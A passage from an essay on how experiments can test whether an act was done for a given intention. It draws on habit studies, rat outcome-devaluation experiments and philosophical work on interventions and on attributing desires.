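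Experimenters can also give people too little time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised four responses and then had to change two of them. Those with more practice made more habitual errors, but only when they had to respond very quickly. This is some of the best evidence that practice creates habits in people. Yet *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that, under time pressure, devaluation tests and tests with changed responses gave different results. So it may matter whether we ask someone to stop doing something or to do something else.

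### Changing one mental state at a time

To test the intention counterfactual directly, an experimenter would have to remove one intention and change nothing else that affects the act. Random assignment makes the treatment independent of the other causes of the act, as Woodward's definition of an intervention requires, but the treatment may still affect the act by another route. For example, telling the woman at the stove that her noodles are mouldy may remove her intention to boil water, but it may also spoil her appetite or send her out to a restaurant. The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that psychological interventions usually change several things at once, and that it is difficult to measure what they have changed.

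Adams and Dickinson used a control group of rats that had also been ill, so most of the side effects of the injections cancelled out when they compared the two groups. To do the same with the noodles, we might tell another woman that some food she had no plans to cook was mouldy, but this works only if both pieces of news have the same side effects.

Even in rats, "no longer wants the food" may not describe a single state. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar water kept pressing the lever for it until they had tasted it again. Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without a second taste. To try to explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They injected half of the rats immediately afterwards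 to make them ill, and the other half six hours later, too late to create an aversion. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action too.

After one injection and before a second taste, it is unclear whether the rat wants sugar water. The action closest to the reward suggests that it doesn't, but the earlier action suggests that it still does. If we used these results to decide what the rat was acting for, we would conclude that the second action was for the sugar water and the first was not, even though the first was useful only as a step towards it. A better explanation is that the injection had changed one of the processes behind the rat's behaviour but not yet the other.

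Heyes and Dickinson, defending their criteria for attributing beliefs and desires to animals, accept that we can't test an attribution in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing a lever, we can give up the claim that it was pressing for food, or keep the claim and suppose that the rat still wants the food or hasn't understood the lever. They therefore recommend their criteria for their practical value rather than as logical proof. Experiments can make some of these alternatives much less likely, for instance by checking whether the rat will still eat the food, but we still need assumptions about how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations, for example, fit the results of every behavioural experiment as well as they fit a record of everyday behaviour.

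These difficulties are worse for intentions than for wants. The intention counterfactual worked best earlier when we read it as removing one intention without replacing it. An experimenter can make milk unappealing to the woman who walks to the shop, but can't stop her from noticing the empty bread bin. If she still goes, the experimenter has to find out whether she went for bread, and whether bread was part of her original plan.

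If an experimenter could give people the intention to get fit, or withhold it, without affecting anything else, she would rule out confounding. But the training rates with and without the intention would usually still give only a range for how many of the people who trained with it would not have trained without it.
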